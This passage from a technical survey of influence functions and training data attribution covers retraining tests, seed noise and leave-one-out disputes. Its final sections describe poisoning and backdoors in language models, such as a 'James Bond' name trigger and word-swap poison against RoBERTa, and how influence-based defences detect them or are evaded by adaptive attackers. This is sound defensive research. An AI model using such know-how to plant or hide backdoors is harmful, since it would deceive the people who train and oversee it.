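3. Compute $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$, where $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients for the test text and training example, $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct label.
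4. Average over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

The formula in step 3 closely resembles the influence function for logistic regression. The factor $1-p_i$ is the training error, and $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ stands in for the resistance of the other data. The formula leaves out the weights that depend on the model's confidence because they made little difference in practice, but omitting them can change the scale of the scores. In the "great" example, TRAK's formula without the random projection gives a negative review a score of −0.008 for a positive test review, while the true effect on the log-odds is −0.051. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

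The random projection can change how examples rank by influence. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares rankings before and after each approximation. Treating the model as linear and using a leave-one-out formula preserved about 75 to 80 per cent of the most influential examples. The projection distorted the ranking more as $k$ fell, and the match rate for the single most helpful example dropped from 68 per cent at $k = 1{,}350$ to 26 per cent at $k = 450$. Reducing $k$ to save memory may therefore lose the example an investigator is looking for.

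### Three choices that define influence

When two methods rank the training data differently, one natural explanation is that at least one of them is inaccurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods are often estimating different quantities. They define influence by three choices:

- the behaviour measured, such as the loss on a test text or the score for one label
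- the change to the data, such as removing an example or increasing its weight
- the training process that follows, such as full retraining or a single gradient step

With these fixed, the influence of example $i$ is the expected change in the behaviour, $\mathbb{E}[B(\theta_i') - B(\theta)]$, where $B$ is the behaviour and $\theta_i'$ is the parameters resulting from the change and the training process. A method's approximation error is the gap between its estimate and this quantity. In the "great" example, the gap between 0.50 and 0.69 is approximation error, while TracIn and the influence function differ mostly because of the choice of training process.

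To separate the two sources of disagreement, Li and colleagues used a model on which they could calculate the effects almost exactly. They trained a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. They then ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 test images, changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

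| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a weight increase of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a weight increase of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
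| Training process | One gradient step and inverse-Hessian estimate | 0.043 |

The hard margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin takes all the other classes into account and rises exactly when the loss falls, so using it in place of the loss leaves the ranking unchanged. For a classifier with two labels, the loss on a single text depends only on the margin, so the loss and either margin must give the same exact ranking. A spam filter therefore avoids part of the problem that Li and colleagues found with ten classes. The problem can return when effects are added up over several test texts, because the loss gives more weight to texts that the model gets wrong.

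The figure of 0.043 compares the exact result of one gradient step with a damped inverse-Hessian estimate, not with exact retraining. Damping is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because it brings the inverse-Hessian score closer to a plain product of gradients, which is what one small step measures. The comparison therefore suggests that accounting for the other training data can change a ranking almost completely, even on a convex model.

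Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small neural network that classifies photographs. The results for behaviour and training process were similar, but the agreement between removing an example and increasing its weight by 0.001 fell from 0.914 to −0.052. On a convex model, the two changes have nearly opposite effects, so they rank examples the same way once the signs are aligned. Predicting removal from small weight changes relies on this symmetry, which did not hold on this network.

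We can also compare the methods directly on these three choices. In the table below, the classification of leave-one-out, influence functions, similarity and TracIn follows Li and colleagues, and the other entries follow from the methods' formulas.

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Training process | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove one example | Full retraining | $n+1$ trainings | Training is repeatable, or averaged over seeds |
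| Influence function | Usually test loss | Tiny change in weight | Return to a nearby minimum | One inverse-Hessian product per test text, $n$ gradients | Smooth, convex loss at its minimum |
| Feature similarity | Linear output | Add a term that ignores the label | One step, features fixed | $n$ feature vectors | Shared features imply influence |
| Gradient similarity | Test loss | Extra weight | One step | $n$ gradients | The step is small |
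| TracIn | Test loss | Extra weight | Steps summed over checkpoints | $n$ gradients per checkpoint | Plain gradient descent |
| Representer points | Score for one label | None: divides up the existing score | None | $n$ feature vectors | Regularised last layer at its minimum |
| Datamodels | Any output | Random subsets | Full retraining | Thousands of trainings or more | Effects add up |
| TRAK | Log-odds of the correct label | Remove one example | Refit of a linearised model | A few trainings, $n$ gradients for each | Output is nearly linear in the parameters |

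A comparison with leave-one-out retraining therefore tests the methods in different ways. An influence function that does badly on a converged convex model has failed as an approximation, whereas TracIn may do badly simply because it measures contributions during training. But someone choosing which emails to delete from a spam filter's training data needs to know how retraining without them would change the filter, so a score that does badly in this comparison is a poor guide whatever the reason.

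## Retraining experiments: do influence scores predict the effect of removing examples?

Researchers test influence scores directly by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and comparing the resulting change with the predicted one. The scores predict this change well for linear classifiers, including spam filters. For neural networks, the results depend on the number of examples removed and the retraining method, and researchers disagree about what the comparison measures.

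### Removing single images

Koh and Liang ran their checks on images of handwritten digits, not text. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 digits from the standard MNIST collection and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes. Predictions from the stochastic recursion were also accurate, although it sampled only 50,000 images in total.

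For a linear SVM that distinguishes 1s from 7s, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 over the 100 most influential images, using the smoothed hinge loss at $t = 0.001$. A hundred times more smoothing only lowered the correlation to 0.91.

The third model was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. It had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 training steps, so Koh and Liang added damping. The correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. However, after removing an image, they trained the network for another 30,000 steps from its existing weights instead of retraining it from scratch. This avoids the variation that a new random start would cause.

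The choice of images also helped, because the images with the largest scores include both strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones, and a method could get a high correlation largely by getting the signs right. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on a network of almost the same size. The correlation was much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of the scores than for the top images. Even among the top images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

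### Removing groups from linear text classifiers

The effect of removing a large group of examples should be harder to predict than the effect of removing one. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on regularised logistic regressions for five datasets, two of which, Enron spam and CDR, are text. CDR has 24,177 training texts that mention a chemical and a disease, and the classifier decides whether the chemical causes the disease.

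For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples (about 10 to 1,000 emails for Enron). Some groups were random, but most contained examples likely to act together, such as those that shared a feature value, formed a cluster or had large scores for the same test text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 across all the datasets and the three quantities they measured.

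The predicted effects often differed greatly in size from the actual effects. They were generally too small, as in the "great" example, except for groups whose removal should lower the test loss. Koh and colleagues found that the one-step Newton approximation came much closer to the actual effects, so most of the error came from leaving the removed examples in the Hessian.

This error can also change the order of the groups. For a group of identical texts, Koh and colleagues proved that the Newton estimate equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - c$, where $c$ is the group's share of the curvature in that direction. Suppose there is no regularisation and every review has the same curvature. The Newton estimate is then twice the influence estimate for removing five of the ten reviews that contain a rare word, but only 0.5 per cent larger for removing five of the 1,000 that contain a common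 word. If the influence estimates were 0.6 for the rare word and 1.0 for the common one, the Newton estimates would be 1.2 and 1.005.

Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the influence and Newton estimates had opposite signs, so the high correlations they found on real datasets do not hold for all data. They could not fully explain why the correlations were high on those datasets.

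They then looked at groups that arise naturally. The CDR labels came from rules that people had written, and the texts labelled by each rule formed a group. The predicted and actual effects of removing a group on the total test loss had a rank correlation of 1. MultiNLI is a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They grouped its examples by the crowdworker who wrote them. The rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86 for different genres, although this classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 50.4 per cent on three labels.

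Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found a cheap way to correct much of the error in size. They multiply the influence estimate for each example by $1/(1-h_i)$, where

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The leverage $h_i$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from the example itself. For one example, the rescaled estimate is exactly the Newton estimate. For a group, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the rescaled estimates.

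They retrained logistic regressions after removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data. The text datasets were Enron, with 4,137 emails and 3,294 word features, and IMDB, with 40,000 reviews and 512 BERT features. The rescaled predictions were close to the actual effects, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The difference was small on IMDB when there were many more reviews than features, but it grew as they cut the number of reviews. A bag-of-words spam filter has almost as many features as emails, so the correction matters more for it.

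The correction treats each removed example separately, so it works best when the examples affect different weights. In the "great" example, all the reviews affect the same weight and each has a leverage of 0.01. Rescaling only raises the prediction for removing ten negative reviews from 0.500 to 0.505, still well below the true 0.69.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) has a more practical test, which uses influence estimates to propose a set of training texts whose removal should change the label of a given test text. For film reviews in a bag-of-words model, the paper's simpler algorithm found such a set for 78 per cent of test texts, and retraining without the set changed the label for 78 per cent of all test texts. With BERT features, the figures were 79 and 76 per cent. For a dataset of essays, both figures were only 12 per cent. A predicted change of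 label was therefore nearly always right, though the test does not show whether removing smaller sets would have worked.

### Removing a tenth of BERT's training data

Han and colleagues tested influence functions on a BERT model fine-tuned on 10,000 SST-2 examples. They scored each training example by its effect on the model's confidence in its predicted label. Removing a supportive example should lower that confidence, and removing an opposing one should raise it. For each of 50 test sentences, they removed 1,000 training examples at a time, retrained with five random seeds and measured the change in confidence.

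They did the same for an inference model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, each labeled "follows" or "does not follow". The 30 test pairs came from HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

| Tenth of the training data removed | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
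| Most opposing | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

Removing the supportive examples had by far the largest effect on both tasks. On film reviews, removing the opposing examples barely changed confidence, while removing random examples lowered it by 1.67 points. Confidence was therefore 1.84 points higher after removing opposing examples than after removing random ones. The difference on the inference task was similar, at 1.88 points, but no larger than the combined margins of error. The supportive examples may have had more effect partly because a model that is already confident has little room to become more so.

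Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT on these tasks. This is a fair conclusion about large groups of examples, but the experiment provides very little evidence about single examples. A fall of 6 points over 1,000 examples averages 0.006 points each, far less than the variation between seeds. The scores could also rank those 1,000 examples in the wrong order without changing the result, because the experiment removes all of them together.

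A much cruder score, based only on labels, might also pass this test. The most supportive examples probably tend to have the label that the model predicted, so removing them also makes that label rarer. Suppose half of the 10,000 sentences are favourable and all 1,000 removed ones come from that half. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable sentences falls from 1 to 0.8, which by itself could lower the model's confidence in a favourable prediction from 90 per cent to about 88 per cent. Removing random examples with the same label would show how much of the fall was due to the change in label balance, but Han and colleagues drew their random tenth from the whole training set.

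### Deletion curves

Yeh and colleagues removed far fewer examples and varied the number. For each test text, they took out the $k$ training examples with the most supportive scores and retrained, then plotted the change against $k$. Each point on this deletion curve is

$$\text{DEL}_+(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_c(x;\theta_{+k}) - f_c(x;\theta)\right]$$

where $f_c$ is the model's output for the correct label of test text $x$, $\theta_{+k}$ holds the parameters after removal and retraining, and the average is over repeated retrainings. A good score should give a large negative value. A second curve, $\text{DEL}_-$, covers the opposing examples and should be positive.

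They fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and another on 50,000 news texts with four topics. From each training set they removed $k$ examples, with $k$ ranging from 10 to 100, at most 0.2 per cent of the set. For toxicity, they used 40 test comments and retrained ten times for each value of $k$. They also fine-tuned BERT-Base on the full MultiNLI training set and removed between 20 and 5,000 pairs. The table gives the average height of each curve, first for removing supportive examples and then for removing opposing ones.

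| Score | Toxicity | News | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.018 / 0.033 | – |
| Representer points | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.016 / 0.028 | – |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.021 / 0.028 | 0.006 / 0.026 |
| Word overlap | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.004 / 0.005 |
| TracIn, word vectors | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.198 / 0.169 |

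(The inference entry for TracIn on word vectors uses a faster version that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text.)

On toxicity and news, the word-overlap score did several times better than any of the last-layer methods. It multiplies a standard measure of shared words by the sensitivity of the loss to the model's output, and uses nothing else about how the network represents the text. On inference, removing the examples it selected had almost no effect, probably because a single "not" can reverse the label of a pair without changing many words. TracIn on word vectors did well on all three tasks, so it must capture more than word overlap.

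Shared words still seem to account for much of its success. When Yeh and colleagues limited the candidates to the 5,000 comments that overlapped least with the test comment, removing the comments that any of the methods chose left the prediction unchanged. They found an effect only after holding the word vectors fixed during training, and even then TracIn's figure for supportive examples was −0.018 instead of −0.100. The effect also depends on the model. With RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the figure on the full toxicity data was −0.030.

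These curves are better evidence than removing a tenth of the data, because removing 100 of 50,000 examples can hardly change the balance of labels. They show that some scores can find small groups of examples that matter to a fine-tuned BERT, but they do not test whether a score predicts the size of the change. The influence function in the comparison used only the last layer, which may explain its poor result.

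### Are influence functions fragile in deep networks?

Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on networks of increasing size by removing one example at a time. They started with a dataset of flower measurements and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

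Basu and colleagues then tested image classifiers. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation in networks trained with weight decay was 0.87 with about 2,600 parameters, 0.51 with 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. The trend was less clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Weight decay did not always help there, as a 13-layer network had a correlation of 0.63 with it and 0.73 without it. They concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile in general, although they tested no text classifiers.

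Basu and colleagues tested influence scores on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. The correlations between the scores and the measured effects of removing images were below 0.15 for both test images, which raised doubts about the scores. The experiment also raised doubts about the retraining. When they continued training for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

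*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that, in most deep learning, removing an example and continuing to train from the trained weights is not a valid way to measure the true effect of the removal. Basu and colleagues had earlier tried training from scratch on a smaller scale and found similar correlations.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, went further and measured where the mismatch comes from. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

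- The warm-start gap arises because the estimate describes a change near the trained parameters, while a network that starts again may settle somewhere else.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because further training would change the model even with no example removed.
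- Linearisation error comes from extending a straight line from the effect of a tiny change in weight.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. All five parts were small for regularised logistic regression, but for neural networks the first three were much larger than the last two. This was also true of the study's only text model, a two-layer Transformer (the same type of network as BERT) trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank. For that model, the largest part came from stopping training before convergence.

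### The proximal Bregman response

The linearisation and solver errors are mistakes in the calculation. Bae and colleagues argue that the other three gaps mean that influence functions are answering a different question from leave-one-out retraining. Instead, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

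where $\theta^s$ holds the parameters at the end of training, whether or not the model has converged. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For the usual classification loss, it amounts to retraining on the same texts with the model's own predicted probabilities as the labels. The second term raises the loss on the chosen example, and the last comes from damping. The formula therefore describes a trained model that unlearns one example while changing as little else as possible.

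Suppose training on the 100 reviews that contain "great" stops early, with a predicted probability of 0.7 and a weight of 0.847. Removing one negative review and training to the minimum raises the weight by 0.590, but 0.539 of this comes from finishing the training and 0.051 from the removal. With no damping, the proximal Bregman response is a rise of 0.034, and the influence function computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix predicts 0.033. If the original training had reached the minimum, the proximal Bregman response and the change from retraining would be equal, at 0.051.

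Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for MNIST image classifiers with three measured effects of removing a random training image. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
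| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiment used only 20 removals per network, so a rank correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, positive or negative, could be due to chance. Even so, none of the correlations with retraining from scratch is clearly above zero, while all of those with the proximal Bregman response are positive and most are high. The correlations are probably also lower because the removals were random, whereas Koh and Liang chose the images with the largest influence scores.

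Bae and colleagues defined the response so that an influence function is its straight-line approximation, which makes the high correlations less surprising. The correlations show that the approximation is good and that the poor match with retraining is mostly not due to calculation errors. Bae and colleagues argue that the response is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also point out that when training has stopped early, leave-one-out retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer, which is irrelevant to someone investigating that example.

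However, a model that learned from an example and then unlearned it may differ from one that never saw it, particularly if the example affected what the model learned later. The low correlations in the first column are therefore the ones that matter to anyone who plans to delete training texts and retrain. But they come from experiments on images, and none of these studies has a comparable table for a fine-tuned BERT. The warm-start gap might be smaller for BERT, because fine-tuning always starts from the same pretrained weights, apart from a new output layer.

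### Seed noise and the dispute over leave-one-out

Retraining is a useful standard only if it gives roughly the same answer each time. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) reports leave-one-out effects for small convolutional networks trained on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, using different random starting weights. Each full model and its reduced versions started from the same weights. The effects measured from different starting weights had an average correlation of only 0.043 with each other, and 0.008 on a similar set of handwritten letters. Changing only the order of the training data gave correlations of 0.112 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters.

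An influence method that agreed perfectly with one set of leave-one-out effects would therefore agree poorly with the next. A low correlation with a single round of retraining may reflect a poor score, a noisy measurement or both. Some scores were much more consistent, such as TracIn with saved checkpoints, which had a correlation of 0.782 between seeds on the digits. Consistency does not show that a score is accurate, because a score that only counted shared pixels would be the same for every seed.

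K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out is not a gold standard for neural networks, and recommend averaging influence over many versions of the model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the corresponding standard for retraining, the expected leave-one-out effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-i}(\xi)) - L(z_{\text{test}};\theta(\xi))\right]$$

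where $\xi$ stands for everything random in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Wang and colleagues compare this to the average treatment effect in a medical trial, with the removal of the example as the treatment.

Averaging solves the problem in principle but can take tens of thousands of runs. Suppose removing a review changes the loss on a test text by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Reducing the standard error of the average difference to half the effect would take about 20,000 pairs of runs for that one review. If using the same starting point and data order within each pair cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 0.005, 100 pairs are enough. The GPT-2 small experiment in *LoRIF* used such pairs and also averaged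 the influence scores over its 50 full models.

Testing on more texts does not remove the noise either. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all the test texts share each training run, so their errors are correlated. If one run happens to produce a model that is unusually likely to label mixed reviews as positive, this affects the results for every mixed review in the test set. The influence scores also have random errors, because they depend on which trained model the researcher used to compute them.

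*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) recommends using influence scores only where the effect is large compared with the noise, because training on the same dataset can produce many different networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead try to predict the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. They found training examples that drastically changed this distribution without necessarily changing its average. For instance, a training review might make the classifier's score for a borderline film vary more from seed to seed without changing the average, so the expected leave-one-out effect on that score would be zero.

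Another response is to remove more examples at once, as Basu and colleagues suggested after their ImageNet experiment. A larger group usually has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from seed noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* found that the linear datamodeling score dropped significantly when each subset left out only one example. Sindlinger and colleagues compare a GPT-2-type language model trained on the full data with one trained without any of the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. Large groups have the same problem as removing a tenth of BERT's training data, since a score can identify the right group without ranking the examples in it correctly. Fine-tuned text classifiers are small enough to retrain repeatedly with groups of ten or a hundred examples removed, as in the deletion curves.

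## Planted errors and planted poison: do influence scores find the responsible examples?

Retraining can show whether an influence score predicts the effect of removing a text, but in a neural network that effect is often smaller than the random variation between training runs. Researchers can avoid measuring it by planting errors or poison themselves, so they know in advance which examples the scores should find. They flip some labels or add poisoned texts, train the model, score all the training examples and count how many planted ones rank near the top. This may take only one training run. *f-INE* (2025) applies the same test to other kinds of model, using mislabelled images and a poisoned language model with 8 billion parameters.

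### Precision, recall and rare poison

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are planted, and recall is the share of planted examples that the method flags. F1 combines them and is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training reviews are poisoned and a researcher flags the 200 with the highest scores. If 80 of those 200 are poisoned, precision is 40 per cent, recall is 80 per cent and F1 is 53 per cent.

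High precision is hard to achieve when poison is rare, because even a small error rate on the clean texts produces many false alarms. The table shows this for a set of 10,000 texts and a method that flags 90 per cent of the poisoned texts and 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| Poisoned texts | Poisoned texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
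| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The method separates poisoned texts from clean ones equally well in all three rows. Precision therefore means little without the poison rate, which is also the precision random flagging would achieve on average.

Two other measures describe the whole ranking, so they don't depend on how many examples the researcher flags. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking, no matter how rare the poison is. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall, and for a random ranking it is roughly the poison rate. It is more informative when poison is rare because clean examples ranked above planted ones lower it sharply.

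### Flipped labels in a spam filter

In Koh and Liang's test on Enron spam, flipping 10 per cent of the labels gave about 415 wrong labels among 4,147 emails. They trained a logistic regression on word counts and simulated a person checking the emails in order of their scores and correcting any flipped labels. Each email's score was its estimated influence on its own loss, or self-influence. Setting the test text equal to the training text in the formula for logistic regression gives

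$$\Delta(z_i, z_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)^2\; x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

This estimates how much the loss on an email would rise if the model had not trained on that email, so it needs no test data.

Koh and Liang repeated the experiment 40 times with different labels flipped. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking them in order of training loss or at random. Test accuracy also recovered sooner.

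Ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by the training error, $\sigma(-y_i\theta^\top x_i)$, so any advantage of self-influence must come from the factor $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$. This factor is large for emails with unusual words, because few other emails constrain those words' weights. A mislabelled email of this kind can shift the weights towards its wrong label until its loss looks unremarkable. For example, suppose one flipped email has a training error of 0.6 and another has an error of 0.4 but ten times the value of $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$. Ranking by loss puts the first email higher, but the second has more than four times its self-influence. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) similarly explains that the model changes to fit a mislabelled example, whereas the rest of the data already supports a clean one.

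Scores based on test errors can also find flipped labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) adds up each training image's influence on all misclassified test images. Most images with flipped labels scored as highly harmful, for both handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

Koh and Liang's test favours influence scores in two ways. One email in ten was mislabelled, so even checking emails at random would have had a precision of 10 per cent. False alarms did no damage because the simulated checker left correct labels unchanged, whereas an automatic filter that deleted every flagged email would lose clean data.

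### Poison with low loss

A flipped label usually contradicts the rest of the data, so its loss tends to be high. Poisoned texts that share a trigger and a label reinforce the same pattern, so the model may learn them quickly and fit them almost perfectly. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) argue that ordinary influence scores fail to identify such texts. An example that the model classifies confidently has a loss derivative close to zero, so influence functions, TracIn and representer points all give it a low score.

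They demonstrated the problem by adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. A network trained only on the photographs classified handwritten digits almost at random, but one trained with the zeros classified every test zero as an aeroplane. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, but the area under the precision-recall curve for finding them was only 0.03 for influence functions and 0.31 for TracIn with saved checkpoints. A random ranking would score about 0.015. The zeros' training loss was typically several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs.

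Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters. Applied to TracIn with checkpoints, this gives

$$\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)\|\;\|\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)\|}$$

up to a constant, where the sum runs over the checkpoints. They call this gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. A variant rescales each layer separately, so that layers with large gradients do not dominate. On the aeroplane task, GAS raised the area from 0.31 to 0.98. Rescaling raised the figure for influence functions too, but only to 0.22, perhaps because they use only the final parameters, when the zeros' loss is already tiny.

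For text, Hammoudeh and Lowd used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, and the SST-2 film reviews. They added 50 poisoned texts to the 67,349 clean ones, a poison rate of 0.07 per cent. The poisoned texts came from a published attack that swaps words so that the model will misclassify one chosen review. They ran ten trials for each of eight target reviews and scored the training texts by their influence on the target. The table gives the lowest and highest average area under the precision-recall curve among the eight reviews.

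| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Influence function | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| TracIn, step by step | 0.006 | 0.245 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.009 | 0.628 |
| GAS | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| GAS, layer by layer | 0.996 | 1.000 |

GAS was almost perfect, while the ordinary influence function was nearly useless. Hammoudeh and Lowd then deleted the texts with unusually high GAS scores and retrained, repeating until the model no longer gave the target the attacker's label. On average, this removed 99.6 per cent of the poison and 0.02 per cent of the clean texts, so roughly four in five deleted texts were poisoned. Accuracy on other reviews did not fall. The attack's success rate fell from 97.9 per cent to zero, but this was guaranteed because the procedure stops only when the attack has failed.

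These results depend on the defender knowing which review the attacker is targeting. To find the target, Hammoudeh and Lowd looked for test reviews with an unusual number of very influential training texts. For six of the eight targets, this method with GAS ranked the right review first in every trial. They expect it to fail if an attack needs only a few examples, or if poison makes up about a tenth of the data and no longer stands out.

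An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to produce poison with low GAS scores. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on images, the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They did not adapt the text attack, but noted that it has less room to adapt because it can only replace whole tokens (words or parts of words).

### Inverting the meaning of a text

Another approach is to change the test text and see which influence scores change. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, used this to look for a backdoor triggered by the name "James Bond". The attack replaced people's names in training texts with the trigger and labelled those texts positive.

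A training review that helps the model classify "the film is superb" as positive should make it worse at classifying "Not: the film is superb", where the correct label is negative. A poisoned review trains the model to associate a particular name with the positive label. Negating a test sentence leaves that name in place, so the poisoned review's influence should stay strong and keep its sign. Li therefore flags examples whose influence is large and does not reverse.

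A single inversion flagged too many clean texts, so Li used six transformations of three kinds. Some changed individual words, some the phrasing (for example, "Is it not true that …?") and some the grammar. One rule flags the examples whose scores vary most across the transformations. Another, which Li calls voting, flags examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation. The test used 1,000 SST-2 texts, of which 3.3 per cent were poisoned.

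| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 66% | 100% | 79.5% |
| Voting | 100% | 91% | 95.2% |
| Both combined | 33% | 100% | 49.6% |
| Single inversion | 3.5% | 100% | 6.7% |

The variance figures mean that about 50 texts were flagged, including all 33 poisoned ones. Li also set the detection thresholds using two kinds of transformation and tested them on the third, which gave an average F1 of 86 per cent. The rules therefore do not depend entirely on one way of rewriting a sentence.

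Li probably used T5-small, a Google language model with fewer than 100 million parameters, since Li gives the computing time for 1,000 texts on that model. The voting result needs some caution because finding 30 of the 33 poisoned texts with no false alarms would give an accuracy of 99.7 per cent (three errors in 1,000), but Li reports 95.0 per cent.

The gap between 3.5 and 66 per cent also does not measure the benefit of using more transformations than a single inversion, because the figures come from experiments with different data and poison rates. The 3.5 per cent comes from an experiment in which Li fine-tuned T5-small on instruction data from ten tasks. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. About 2 per cent of the data was poisoned, so flagging the same number at random would have found about 13. On the SST-2 sample, a precision of 3.5 per cent with full recall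 would mean flagging about 940 of the 1,000 texts.

Li did not test the six-transformation method on larger models. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, a simple threshold on the scores had a precision of 5.9 per cent when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, barely better than flagging everything. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, using a single inversion, six of the top ten examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were.

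Li also tried an existing defence, deleting the examples with the highest loss, but none of the top 1,000 was poisoned. This supports Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument that backdoor poison often has low loss. It also shows that a method that repairs flipped labels in a spam filter may be useless against a backdoor.

### Failures on images

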